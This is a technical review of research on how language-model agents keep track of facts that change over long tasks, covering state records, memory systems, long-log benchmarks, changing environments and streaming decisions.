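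Whether keeping a record saves tokens depends on how many questions are asked. Parsing a log of 256 events one line at a time used about 117,000 tokens, while reading the whole log once took about 7,000. Answering from the finished record then took about 740 tokens per question, so after about 19 questions this method had used fewer tokens in total than rereading the log for each question. Because every parsing call starts with the same instructions, a server that reuses its earlier computations could reduce that number to about two questions.

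### Why models keep such records badly

The simplest way to get a state record is to ask the model to write one. Guo and Guo had Qwen2.5-14B keep a ledger with one line per fact. Every 16 events, the model rewrote the ledger in at most 256 tokens, using the previous version and the new log lines. After 256 events, answers from the ledger were no better than guessing.

When the same model saw one log line at a time, it parsed 35,743 of 35,744 lines correctly. But only 8 of its 80 final ledgers mentioned the permission in question. The ledgers averaged 171 tokens, so the model had not run out of room. It had dropped entries that seemed inactive, and it could not restore them because it no longer had the old log lines. The prompt's instruction to remove superseded facts may have encouraged it to remove too much.

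Even a small risk of omitting an entry becomes serious when a model rewrites its record many times. If an entry has a 90 per cent chance of surviving each rewrite, it has only a 19 per cent chance (0.9¹⁶) of surviving 16 rewrites. In a simpler test, the complete record would have needed about 83 tokens and the model's ledgers used 80 tokens, yet only 11 of the 80 ledgers mentioned the right permission.

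Guo and Guo gave more and more of the work to ordinary code to find out which part causes the errors. The table shows balanced accuracy in per cent after 256 events. The named model gives the final answer in every row.

| Method | Qwen2.5-14B | phi-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Model rewrites a ledger | 50 | 60 |
| Model adds, changes and deletes facts in a list | 59 | 54 |
| Model rewrites a table using parsed updates | 59 | 58 |
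| Code keeps the table, model fills in changed entries | 69–70 | 53–61 |
| Code applies the transition rule to parsed updates | 80 | 84 |
| Code selects the relevant log lines when a question arrives | 78 | 89 |
| Model reads the whole log and reasons at length | 64 | 73 |

The models still did badly when they received parsed updates, so parsing isn't the main problem. Preventing them from deleting entries helped Qwen2.5-14B but not phi-4, so omission explains only part of the failure. The models also wrote wrong values because they had trouble applying the rule. When code applied the rule and also computed the final answer, accuracy was 98 per cent. This suggests that when code built the record and the model answered from it, most of the remaining errors came from the model misreading the record.

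Published memory systems that leave these decisions to a model did no better. Guo and Guo rebuilt StateMem, in which a model flags the earlier facts that a new message replaces. Their version scored 63 per cent with Qwen2.5-14B and 64 per cent with phi-4, even with the access policy in its instructions. It did especially badly when a high-ranking decision came before a low-ranking one, because it treats the newer fact as correct.

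### Selecting by dependency when a question arrives

Selecting log lines at question time worked about as well as keeping a record, and the differences in the table are within the margin of error. For each question, a program searched the whole log for lines about the permission itself, the service's groups, those groups' access to the resource, and the resource's change windows. It found about three lines on average, and applying the rules to those lines always gave the right answer.

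Many memory stores search by similarity instead. Mem0, a widely available memory library, retrieved ten memories by similarity and scored 46 per cent with Qwen2.5-14B and 55 per cent with phi-4. Its search found text about the right resource but did not rank the latest event higher. The dependency search succeeds because its author specified in advance which kinds of events can affect the answer.

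Selecting lines from the log requires keeping the entire log and having the question first. The model must also apply the rules to the selected lines, and it can make mistakes even when there are few of them. After only 64 events, phi-4 scored 61 per cent with the selected lines, 31 points lower than with a state record. A state record does the same selection in advance for every possible question and needs space only for the current state, but it loses information if that space is too small. With room for 32 entries, a limited record was as accurate as an unlimited one, but with room for 8 or 16, accuracy fell to between 55 and 61 per cent.

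### Training a model to keep its notes current

Stronger models also lose information when they keep their own notes. In *Supersede*, Patel (2026) tested models on 78 questions about facts that change during realistic conversations, such as where a friend lives. The model read one session at a time, rewrote its notes after each one, and answered from the notes alone. The notes were limited to 300 characters. GPT-5.4 scored 92 per cent with the full conversations and 77 per cent with its notes. GPT-4.1-mini scored 82 and 63 per cent, respectively.

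Many of these errors were omissions rather than outdated answers. For example, when asked where Rachel had moved, GPT-5.4 replied that it had no information about her. Patel tested only facts that had changed, so the results don't show whether these are harder to keep in notes than facts that stayed the same.

The tight limit on the notes' length doesn't fully explain the loss. When unrelated sessions extended the conversations from about 2 sessions to 48, GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy on 25 of the questions fell from 68 to 28 per cent. It stayed at 28 per cent when the notes could be 24 times as long. This agrees with the ledger experiment, where models left things out even when they had space.

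Patel then trained Qwen2.5-3B by reinforcement learning on 2,000 artificial conversations, rewarding it whenever its final answer gave the current value. Its success rate during training rose from 66 to 97 per cent. On the 78 realistic questions, its correct answers rose from 7 to 13, or from 9.0 to 16.7 per cent. There was only one training run, and a difference of six answers could be due to chance. GPT-4.1-mini, without this training, scored 57.7 per cent under the same marking. The result is an early sign that training can help, but it is far from a working solution. The training conversations may also have been too easy, since the model stopped learning once it got nearly all of them right. The gains in BeliefTrack were much larger, but there the model could reread all the evidence.

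### State records for less predictable tasks

An access log follows exact rules, but an agent looking for the cause of a software failure has to revise uncertain conclusions. Three systems from 2026 let a language model update a record that has more structure than free-form notes.

PoS, a system by Luo and colleagues, keeps a record of relevant objects, their condition and how they relate to one another, with a source and a confidence level for each entry. It also lists what the agent still has to find out and do. After each observation, the model drafts an update. A separate check then looks for contradictions, such as a microwave recorded as both open and closed, and for claims the evidence doesn't support. The model revises the draft before it acts. If the agent stops making progress, PoS also restricts its next actions, for example by ruling out a step it keeps repeating.

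*FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides the record into small entries for requirements, observations, judgements and results. The model changes individual entries instead of rewriting the whole record. Entries from earlier requests stay in storage, and the model receives only a short summary of each until it retrieves more.

*Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trains two models together. One maintains a list of claims about the world, each with one of seven labels from "confirmed" to "unknown". The other chooses actions from this list and the latest observation, without seeing the rest of the history. The paper trains the models on one type of text adventure game and tests them on that type and two others.

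The table shows success rates or accuracy in per cent. It compares PoS against the best of five other methods, FlowState against using the full history, and Agent-BRACE against a model trained to choose actions directly.

| System and model | Task | Comparison | State record |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoS, Qwen3.7-Plus | Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 72.4 | 88.8 |
| PoS, Qwen3.7-Plus | Tasks in long contexts (LOCA-Bench) | 52.6 | 56.4 |
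| PoS, Qwen3.7-Plus | Causes of software failures (RCA-100) | 28.2 | 38.8 |
| PoS, Qwen3.7-Plus | Medical diagnosis (ClinDiag) | 41.9 | 45.0 |
| FlowState, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Linked tasks (MemoryArena) | 21.3 | 25.9 |
| FlowState, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Customer service (τ³-Bench) | 65.9 | 79.8 |
| Agent-BRACE, Qwen2.5-3B | Text adventures | 58.3 | 72.8 |
| Agent-BRACE, Qwen3-4B | Text adventures | 74.0 | 79.3 |

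The gains vary by task and model. On household tasks, PoS added 16.4 points with Qwen3.7-Plus but only 2.2 with Kimi-K3 and 1.5 with GLM-5.3, both of which already did well without it. On the software failures, it added about 9 to 11 points with all three models. FlowState raised the success rate on MemoryArena's shopping tasks from zero to 5.3 per cent and on its travel tasks from 0.4 to 0.7 per cent, so the agent still failed nearly all of them. On cooking games, Agent-BRACE with Qwen3-4B scored 69.0 per cent, while its baseline scored 75.5 per cent.

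These gains depended on more than keeping a record. Without the consistency check, PoS did no better overall on LOCA-Bench than the full history, scoring 44.6, 67.4 and 62.7 per cent with the three models, compared with 43.6, 69.7 and 62.9 per cent. In Agent-BRACE, training mattered most, and accuracy fell by about 22 points when Singh and colleagues trained only the model that chooses actions.

These systems also differ greatly in how many tokens they use. On the software failures, PoS used about five times as many tokens as an agent that read the full history. FlowState used 43 per cent fewer on MemoryArena and 41 per cent fewer on τ³-Bench.

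### Knowing in advance what to track

A state record contains only what someone decided to track. In the access logs, an event that fitted none of the parser's categories would be lost. Singh and colleagues specified by hand that the record should cover the agent's location, connections between rooms, objects, possessions and progress. When they removed this guidance and the example records used to prepare the model, Qwen3-4B's average fell from 79.3 to 69.3 per cent, below the 74.0 per cent of the model trained without a record.

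One solution is to also store the original evidence. Li and colleagues give the example of a user who books hotel A for $200 and later sees hotel B for $160. Cancelling the first booking incurs an $80 fee, so switching would bring the total to $240. A record that contained only "hotel A, $200" would leave out the fee. In FlowState, the booking entry links to the terms, so the agent can look them up when the new price makes them relevant.

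Keeping original evidence helps only if the model recognises early that it might matter, because FlowState keeps a tool's original output only if the model has created an entry that refers to it. Archiving everything would be safer, but the agent would then have to search for the right document. The experiments don't show how much FlowState gains from keeping original evidence. When Li and colleagues removed the lookup function, they put all earlier entries in the prompt instead, which tests selective access but not the value of the underlying documents.

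### When a parsing error persists

A person who rereads the whole history can notice an earlier mistake, but an agent that has only a state record may carry it forward indefinitely. How long the error lasts depends on the transition rule.

Suppose all sources have the same rank, grants and withdrawals alternate, and the parser misses 10 per cent of events and reads 5 per cent as their opposite. The final answer is wrong if the parser reverses the last event (5 per cent), or if it misses that event and correctly reads the opposite one before it (10 per cent of 85 per cent, or 8.5 per cent). Longer runs of missed events raise the total only from 13.5 to 13.6 per cent. In simulations by Guo and Guo, the error rate was the same for 3, 9 and 33 events, because each event the parser reads replaces the previous record.

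Ranking sources removes this protection. If the parser mistakes a message from the operations console for one from the security office, that message can overturn a genuine security decision, and later console messages can't correct the error. When the parser also misread the source of 6 per cent of events, the error rate was 24 per cent with 2 lower-ranking events after the decisive one, 37 per cent with 8, and 70 per cent with 32.

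Capable parsers, however, make very few errors on such lines. In the Qwen2.5 family, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, parsed 27 per cent of lines correctly, compared with 93 per cent for the 3-billion model and almost 100 per cent for models with 7 billion or more. After phi-4 reworded the logs, Qwen2.5-14B still parsed 97.9 per cent of lines correctly, and answers from the record were 80 to 83 per cent accurate after 256 events. Most of the parsing errors came from names that phi-4 had changed by mistake.

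Developers can also correct errors that follow a pattern. The 1.5-billion-parameter parser misread almost every grant in the same way. Guo and Guo used separate examples to find which event each misreading most likely stood for, then substituted that event. This cut the error rate after 64 events from 45 to 4 per cent. But the correction partly depends on familiar wording. For the smallest parser, the benefit after 256 events disappeared when the examples used different phrases from the test.

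No line in the access logs referred to another line, as "undo the last change" does. A parser that sees one message at a time could not interpret that instruction, so its near-perfect score would not carry over to ordinary email. PoS avoids this limitation by checking each update against the available evidence, but the check relies on a language model and can make mistakes.

### Tasks without a complete rule

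People wrote the transition rule for the access logs, and the policy covered every case. To see whether a model could write the rule instead, Guo and Guo gave Claude Opus 5.5 the policy but not their code. Its program disagreed with theirs in 257 of 2,000 test histories, all because the instructions didn't specify whether "reconfirming" a withdrawn permission restored it. Once Guo and Guo clarified this, the two programs agreed on every history. A weaker model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, still got the ranking of sources wrong after the same clarification.

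Capable models can therefore turn a clear policy into code, but many tasks have no clear policy. No rule can cover every possible cause of a software failure, or determine from a request for flights whether the manager still plans to give the opening speech. Systems such as PoS let the model judge these cases and record its uncertainty. Their results on diagnosis show that this can work, although accuracy was 55 per cent or less on both benchmarks, even with the strongest model tested.

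The uncertainty that a model records can be unreliable. Singh and colleagues converted Agent-BRACE's labels into probabilities and evaluated them with the Brier score, the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability assigned to a claim and y is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower scores are better. Agent-BRACE's score improved from 0.40 at the start of a game to 0.28, which is still worse than the 0.25 it would get by assigning 50 per cent to every claim. The conversion may be partly responsible, because it treated "unknown" as a probability of zero. The labels were still useful for choosing actions. When only "confirmed" and "unknown" were available, Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 79.3 to 65.3 per cent.

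An agent can also use exact rules for only part of a task. In the launch example, code could store the launch date and the venue's ten-day notice period and recalculate the booking deadline whenever either changes. The model would still have to decide whether a message actually changes the launch date and whether to ask the manager about the speech.

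## How far the failures affect current agents

Much of the evidence on tracking failures comes from small or older models that worked without tools. The strongest agents of late 2026 often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Any trouble they still have keeping track of changes doesn't prevent them from doing long tasks.

### Why long tasks can succeed

The usual measure of how long a task an agent can handle is its time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, defines this as the length of task at which an agent has a given chance of success. Length means the time a human expert needs. The standard calculation assumes that the log-odds of success fall in a straight line as the logarithm of that time increases:

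ln(p / (1 − p)) = b (ln h − ln t)

Here p is the probability of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If h were 27 hours and b were 1, the agent would succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 7 hours, because 80 per cent is odds of 4 to 1, which require t = h/4.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The 50 per cent horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

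These figures are rough. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks taking humans 30 minutes are hardly harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. A 27-hour horizon could therefore be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours, and even the low end is a long task.

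One likely reason for this success is that much of the current state of a software project exists outside the model. An agent that has lost track of whether it renamed a function can open the file, which contains only the latest version. If it relied on the old name, a test will probably fail. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps and has a 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake at each one. Without checks, its chance of finishing without a mistake is about 0.004 per cent. If checks let it find and repair 99 per cent of its mistakes, its chance of finishing with no mistakes left is about 90 per cent.

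Time horizons are based only on whether the agent succeeded, so they don't show how much it relied on checking. Models seem weaker where checking is harder. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. This may reflect poor judgement rather than a failure to keep track of what was currently true.

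### Logs of 2,048 dependent operations

Guo and colleagues tested strong reasoning models in a setting with nothing to check except the history. Their logs describe 16 slots that hold parcels or software builds, each with its own identifier. An operation called a handoff moves the contents of two, three or four slots around a cycle. It takes effect only if the log marks it as committed and it belongs to the production branch. With three slots, a log could look like this:

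| Entry | Operation | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A | B | C |
| 1 | Production, committed: 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 | C | A | B |
| 2 | Sandbox, committed: 1 → 2 → 1 | C | A | B |
| 3 | Production, aborted: 1 → 3 → 1 | C | A | B |
| 4 | Production, committed: 2 → 3 → 2 | C | B | A |

A reader can find out what slot 3 holds at the end by working forwards through all the slots or by tracing slot 3 backwards. Its contents came from slot 2 in entry 4, and slot 2's contents had come from slot 1 in entry 1, so slot 3 holds A.

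The real logs have 2,048 operations and take up 52,000 to 67,000 tokens, far less than the models' context windows. The models could reason at length but had no tools. For comparison, they also answered each question from a snapshot that listed the final contents of every slot.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Cut off | Correct from the snapshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 of 40 | 31 | 0 | 40 of 40 |
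| Claude Opus 4.8 | 18 of 40 | 13 | 9 | 40 of 40 |

All of Sol's failures were wrong answers. In nine of Opus's 22 failures, the model reached its output limit of 128,000 tokens before giving an answer. Of the 31 answers it completed, 58 per cent were right. It traced the slot backwards in all 31, whereas in six of the nine unfinished attempts it had started working forwards through all 16 slots. In a pilot test, Claude Sonnet 5 reached its output limit on all four logs it received.

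Every wrong answer from Opus was an earlier occupant of the slot, but this is only weak evidence that the answers were stale. The contents of a slot change so often in these logs that nearly all the identifiers have probably been there at some point, so almost any wrong answer would be an earlier occupant, whatever its cause.

In one failure that Guo and colleagues examined, Opus traced 210 moves correctly, back to operation 514, and then misread one. At that rate, tracing the whole log takes about 280 moves. The models were very reliable at each move, but a single slip makes the final answer wrong. If the other logs are similar and slips are independent, an accuracy of 58 per cent corresponds to about 99.8 per cent per move, and Sol's 22.5 per cent to about 99.5 per cent.

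Further tests suggest that much of the difficulty is in finding the next relevant entry. Sol had failed on all four pilot logs, but it answered all four correctly when the researchers removed the operations that didn't affect the answer. It also did so when the full log included an accurate snapshot shortly before the last 512 operations. The researchers planned to collect 80 answers in a larger follow-up, with the irrelevant operations either removed or cancelled. Their service credit ran out after 18 answers, all of which were correct.

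An agent with a command line could write a short program to replay such a log exactly. The results therefore matter most for agents that have to follow changes by reading alone, or that don't use a program when they should.

### Operations that take effect later

In another version of the logs, some handoffs stay pending until a later line confirms them, and they then move whatever the slots contain at that point. Opus 4.8 answered 12 of 17 questions correctly on these 1,024-line logs, and 16 of 17 when the same changes appeared in full on the lines where they took effect. It made errors on five logs only in the delayed version and on one log only in the other, a difference that could be due to chance.

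One error shows why delayed confirmation might be harder. A handoff involving slot 14 was proposed on line 876 and confirmed on line 1007, which referred to it only by the number 876. Opus wrongly concluded that no later operation had affected slot 14. A search for the slot's name would have found the proposal but not the confirmation. Similarly, a manager who replies "approved" to last week's proposal changes the plan without naming what changes.

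### Decisions based on updated requirements

Models did far better when updates set requirements instead of moving objects. In Guo and colleagues' procurement tasks, an assistant tracks the requirements for six projects and must book the cheapest venue, caterer and shuttle that meet one project's current requirements. Shared defaults apply until a project has its own value, and later messages can withdraw earlier ones. In the scheduling tasks, an agent must find times and rooms for two sessions, and the history includes old planning proposals that later changes may have invalidated. Some questions ask for only one booking or session.

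The histories contained 24 or 96 updates, and each model was scored on 96 answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 95 optimal answers, GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro gave 92 each, and Claude Sonnet 5 gave 88. Every answer that the scoring program could interpret was optimal. The other 17 answers, across all four models, were in the wrong format, stopped at the output limit or failed for technical reasons.

In a smaller test, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had to decide which of 16 programming tools to rerun after some files had changed. A stored result was usable only if every file and earlier result it depended on was still valid, much as in a truth maintenance system. Both models found the smallest correct set of tools to rerun in all six cases.

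These results agree with the simple overwrite tests, which GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also passed. In both kinds of task, the current value of a requirement or variable doesn't depend on a long series of earlier results. In the handoff logs, however, each move depends on the outcome of earlier moves, so one mistake can carry through to the end.

### Evidence spread through tool output

A working agent's history is mostly tool output, which is often less tidy than a numbered log. *AgentLongBench* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses such histories, taken from a guessing game in which an agent tries to identify a hidden item. After each wrong guess, the agent learns which attributes match and whether numerical ones are too high or too low. It can also use a tool that lists possible items. The researchers generated these games automatically, then asked models questions about histories of 32,000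 to 4 million tokens.

They also measured how much text a model must read to collect the evidence for one answer. The table shows GPT-4.1's accuracy on histories that were each 128,000 tokens long.

| Form of the history | Question about | Tokens to go through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many turns, short tool output | Feedback on guesses | 2,044 | 47.3% |
| Many turns, short tool output | Tool output | 3,041 | 36.0% |
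| Few turns, long tool output | Feedback on guesses | 536 | 68.2% |
| Few turns, long tool output | Tool output | 11,440 | 25.3% |

Accuracy fell as the amount of necessary text rose, although the total length stayed the same. The questions about feedback and tool output were also of different kinds, so the amount of text may not explain the whole difference.

Models relied partly on what they already knew. When the items were Pokémon characters, GPT-4.1 identified the hidden one from all the clues in about 30 to 40 per cent of the shorter histories. When codes replaced the names and attributes, nearly all models scored close to zero on this task. At most history lengths, Qwen3-30B did better with the full history than with any of four memory systems, probably because the puzzle needs every clue and the memory systems lost some.

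The hidden item stays the same throughout a game, so no clue becomes outdated. *AgentLongBench* therefore measures whether a model can combine evidence from a long history, which tracking what is currently true often requires, but it doesn't test whether the model discards what is no longer true. The models also date from 2025, and their scores varied widely. Grok 4.1 scored above 50 per cent at 2 million tokens, while GPT-4.1 fell below 30 per cent at 1 million.

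### When the environment changes during a task

Checking again helps only if the agent does it. Many benchmarks don't test whether it does because, as *STT-Arena* (2026) points out, nothing in their environments changes unless the agent changes it. In *STT-Arena*, time or location can trigger an abrupt change at any step.

Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026), in *EnvOS*, changed a value after the agent had seen it. In one task, the agent had to book a clinic appointment using email, a calendar and a booking portal. Once the portal had shown the location of a session, the software moved the session without announcing it. In the other task, the agent had to approve an insurance claim, and the policy's limit changed before it worked out the amount:

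approved amount = min(claim − deductible, current limit)

For a $900 claim with a $100 deductible, lowering the limit from $1,000 to $600 would reduce the correct amount from $800 to $600. The agent could reopen the original page at any time. The table shows how many tasks each model completed correctly, broken down by what it saw just before its final action.

| Task and model | Nothing extra | Reminder with a link | Current value |
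|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic, Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 16 | 2 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Insurance, Claude Opus 5 | 10 of 10 | – | 10 of 10 |
| Insurance, Claude Sonnet 5 | 1 of 10 | – | 9 of 10 |
| Insurance, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 10 | – | 5 of 10 |

Opus 5 rechecked the insurance policy without a reminder, but in the clinic task even a reminder and a link seldom led to a correct booking. The wording may partly explain the difference, since only the insurance instructions referred to the policy in force at the time of approval. Showing the new location directly also saved the agent some of its 48 allowed actions.

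These errors differ from misreading the history, which did not yet contain the new value. Even an agent with a perfect memory would have had to look again to avoid them. The samples are small, and Sonnet 5's improvement was no longer statistically significant after correction for all the paper's comparisons. The agents also received only a short memo and their recent actions at each step, so the same models might do better in other software.

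An agent can't recheck everything before every action, so it has to judge what is likely to have changed. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) tests this by making unannounced changes between tasks, which an agent can discover only from tool output. The agent's budget is enough to check and correct what it has learned, but not to relearn everything. *EvoArena* (2026) uses successive versions of command-line tasks, codebases and user preferences, and agents must adapt to each version while keeping what still applies. *AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes hidden rules, so agents have to decide when to explore again. It reports that current agents remain limited in exploring and adapting, even in its simplified settings.

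### Correct answers that arrive too late

In live applications, the situation can change while a model is still working out its answer. Lin and Wang (2026) study this in *StreamDecisionBench*. One of their examples is a call centre where the software must pause its recording while a customer reads out card details. The software applies the model's latest decision until a newer one arrives. In-force accuracy is the share of time during which the decision being applied is correct:

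A = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ 1[d(t) = y*(t)] dt

T is the length of the stream, d(t) is the decision in force at time t, and y*(t) is the correct decision at that time. The bracket is 1 when the two decisions match and 0 when they don't.

Suppose a customer reads out a card number from second 6 to second 14 of a 20-second call. The model receives an update every two seconds and always answers correctly, but each answer takes two seconds.

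| Seconds | Correct command | Command in force | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | Record | None yet | No |
| 2–6 | Record | Record | Yes |
| 6–8 | Pause | Record | No |
| 8–14 | Pause | Pause | Yes |
| 14–16 | Record | Pause | No |
| 16–20 | Record | Record | Yes |

Every answer is right for the update that prompted it, yet the correct command is in force for only 14 of the 20 seconds, or 70 per cent. The recorder also captures the first two seconds of the card number. For a model that is always right but L seconds late, the general formula is

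A = 1 − KL/T

K is the number of periods during which the correct decision stays the same. Here K is three, and each period must last longer than L. A model that takes 0.2 seconds would lose only 3 per cent of the time to delay, but if it were right only two thirds of the time, its in-force accuracy would be about 0.97 × 2/3, or 65 per cent.

Lin and Wang's eight scenarios cover programming, an assembly station, support calls and a voice-controlled presentation. The score in the table averages in-force accuracy over update intervals from half a second to eight seconds, with equal weight for each doubling of the interval.

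| Model | Median response time | Correct, ignoring time | In-force score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low reasoning effort | 2.35 s | 99.9% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low reasoning effort | 2.13 s | 95.8% | 52.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, no reasoning | about 1.4 s | 81.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low reasoning effort | 2.44 s | 89.9% | 45.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, no reasoning | about 1.3 s | 43.5% | 30.9% |
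| Jev | 0.23 s | 62.4% | 58.5% |

The three models that reasoned had outdated answers in force 42 to 47 per cent of the time; these answers had been right when chosen. Jev's answers were outdated only 4 per cent of the time, but wrong because of poor judgement 35 per cent of the time. Turning off reasoning helped Terra, which stayed fairly accurate, but hurt Luna, which lost more accuracy. The ranking also depends on how fast the situation changes. With an update every eight seconds, Astra was the best of the six, with the correct decision in force 87.5 per cent of the time.

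Combining a fast model with a slower one that corrects it can work better than using either alone. The best combination, a fast model called Perplexity Decider with corrections from Astra, scored 69.5 per cent, against 63.4 per cent for the fast model alone. Lin and Wang calculated these scores from separate recordings, so they haven't shown how the two models would perform when running together.

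The software must also discard a late answer if it is based on an older state than the decision already in force. With updates every second, Jev and Terra together scored 56.7 per cent with this rule and 49.4 per cent without it. Without the rule, late answers can replace newer ones, so the software brings back outdated decisions even if both models read their inputs correctly.

Astra's accuracy without time limits is also good evidence that it can keep track of what is currently true. Each request contained the rules and the full history of evidence, including many events that should leave the decision unchanged. Astra gave the correct decision in 1,438 of 1,440 cases, even at low reasoning effort, so it hardly ever failed to update or updated without cause. But no history had more than 60 steps, and Lin and Wang wrote all of them for the test.

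### How often deployed agents fail

Guo's and Lin's teams tested different models, and neither tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. Some indirect evidence suggests that newer models may handle long chains of changes better. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how well that model does without writing out its reasoning, and puts its 50 per cent horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. An earlier forecast, based on data up to April 2026, had expected models to pass 7 minutes by 2028. GPT-6 Astra did much better on tasks that need several steps in sequence, such as looking up an entry that leads to another. Tracing a slot through a handoff log needs similar steps, but hundreds of them among unrelated entries.

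Even a perfect score on such logs would not show how rarely an agent fails in ordinary use. The rate at which agents miss changes depends on two things:

P(missed change) = P(relevant change) × P(agent misses it, given that it occurs)

If 5 per cent of tasks involve a relevant change and the agent misses it in 30 per cent of those, it acts on outdated information in 1.5 per cent of all tasks. Unwarranted updates add further errors, since they can happen when nothing has changed. Tests that include a change in every case can estimate only the rate of missed changes, often under unusually hard conditions. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their dialogues and logs don't measure how common the failures are in deployed agents.

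Data from real work would help if it identified the cause of each failure. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with figures on AI use inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 per cent success rate, the horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than benchmarks. Information that changes during a task may be part of that mess, but so may unclear goals or missing context, and the ratios don't show how much each contributes.

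Huang and colleagues came closer to a direct count by looking for carried-over errors in real conversations, but those conversations were not long tasks with tools. A reliable estimate for agents would need a representative sample of their work, a record of what was true at each step, and a check of whether outdated information caused each failure.
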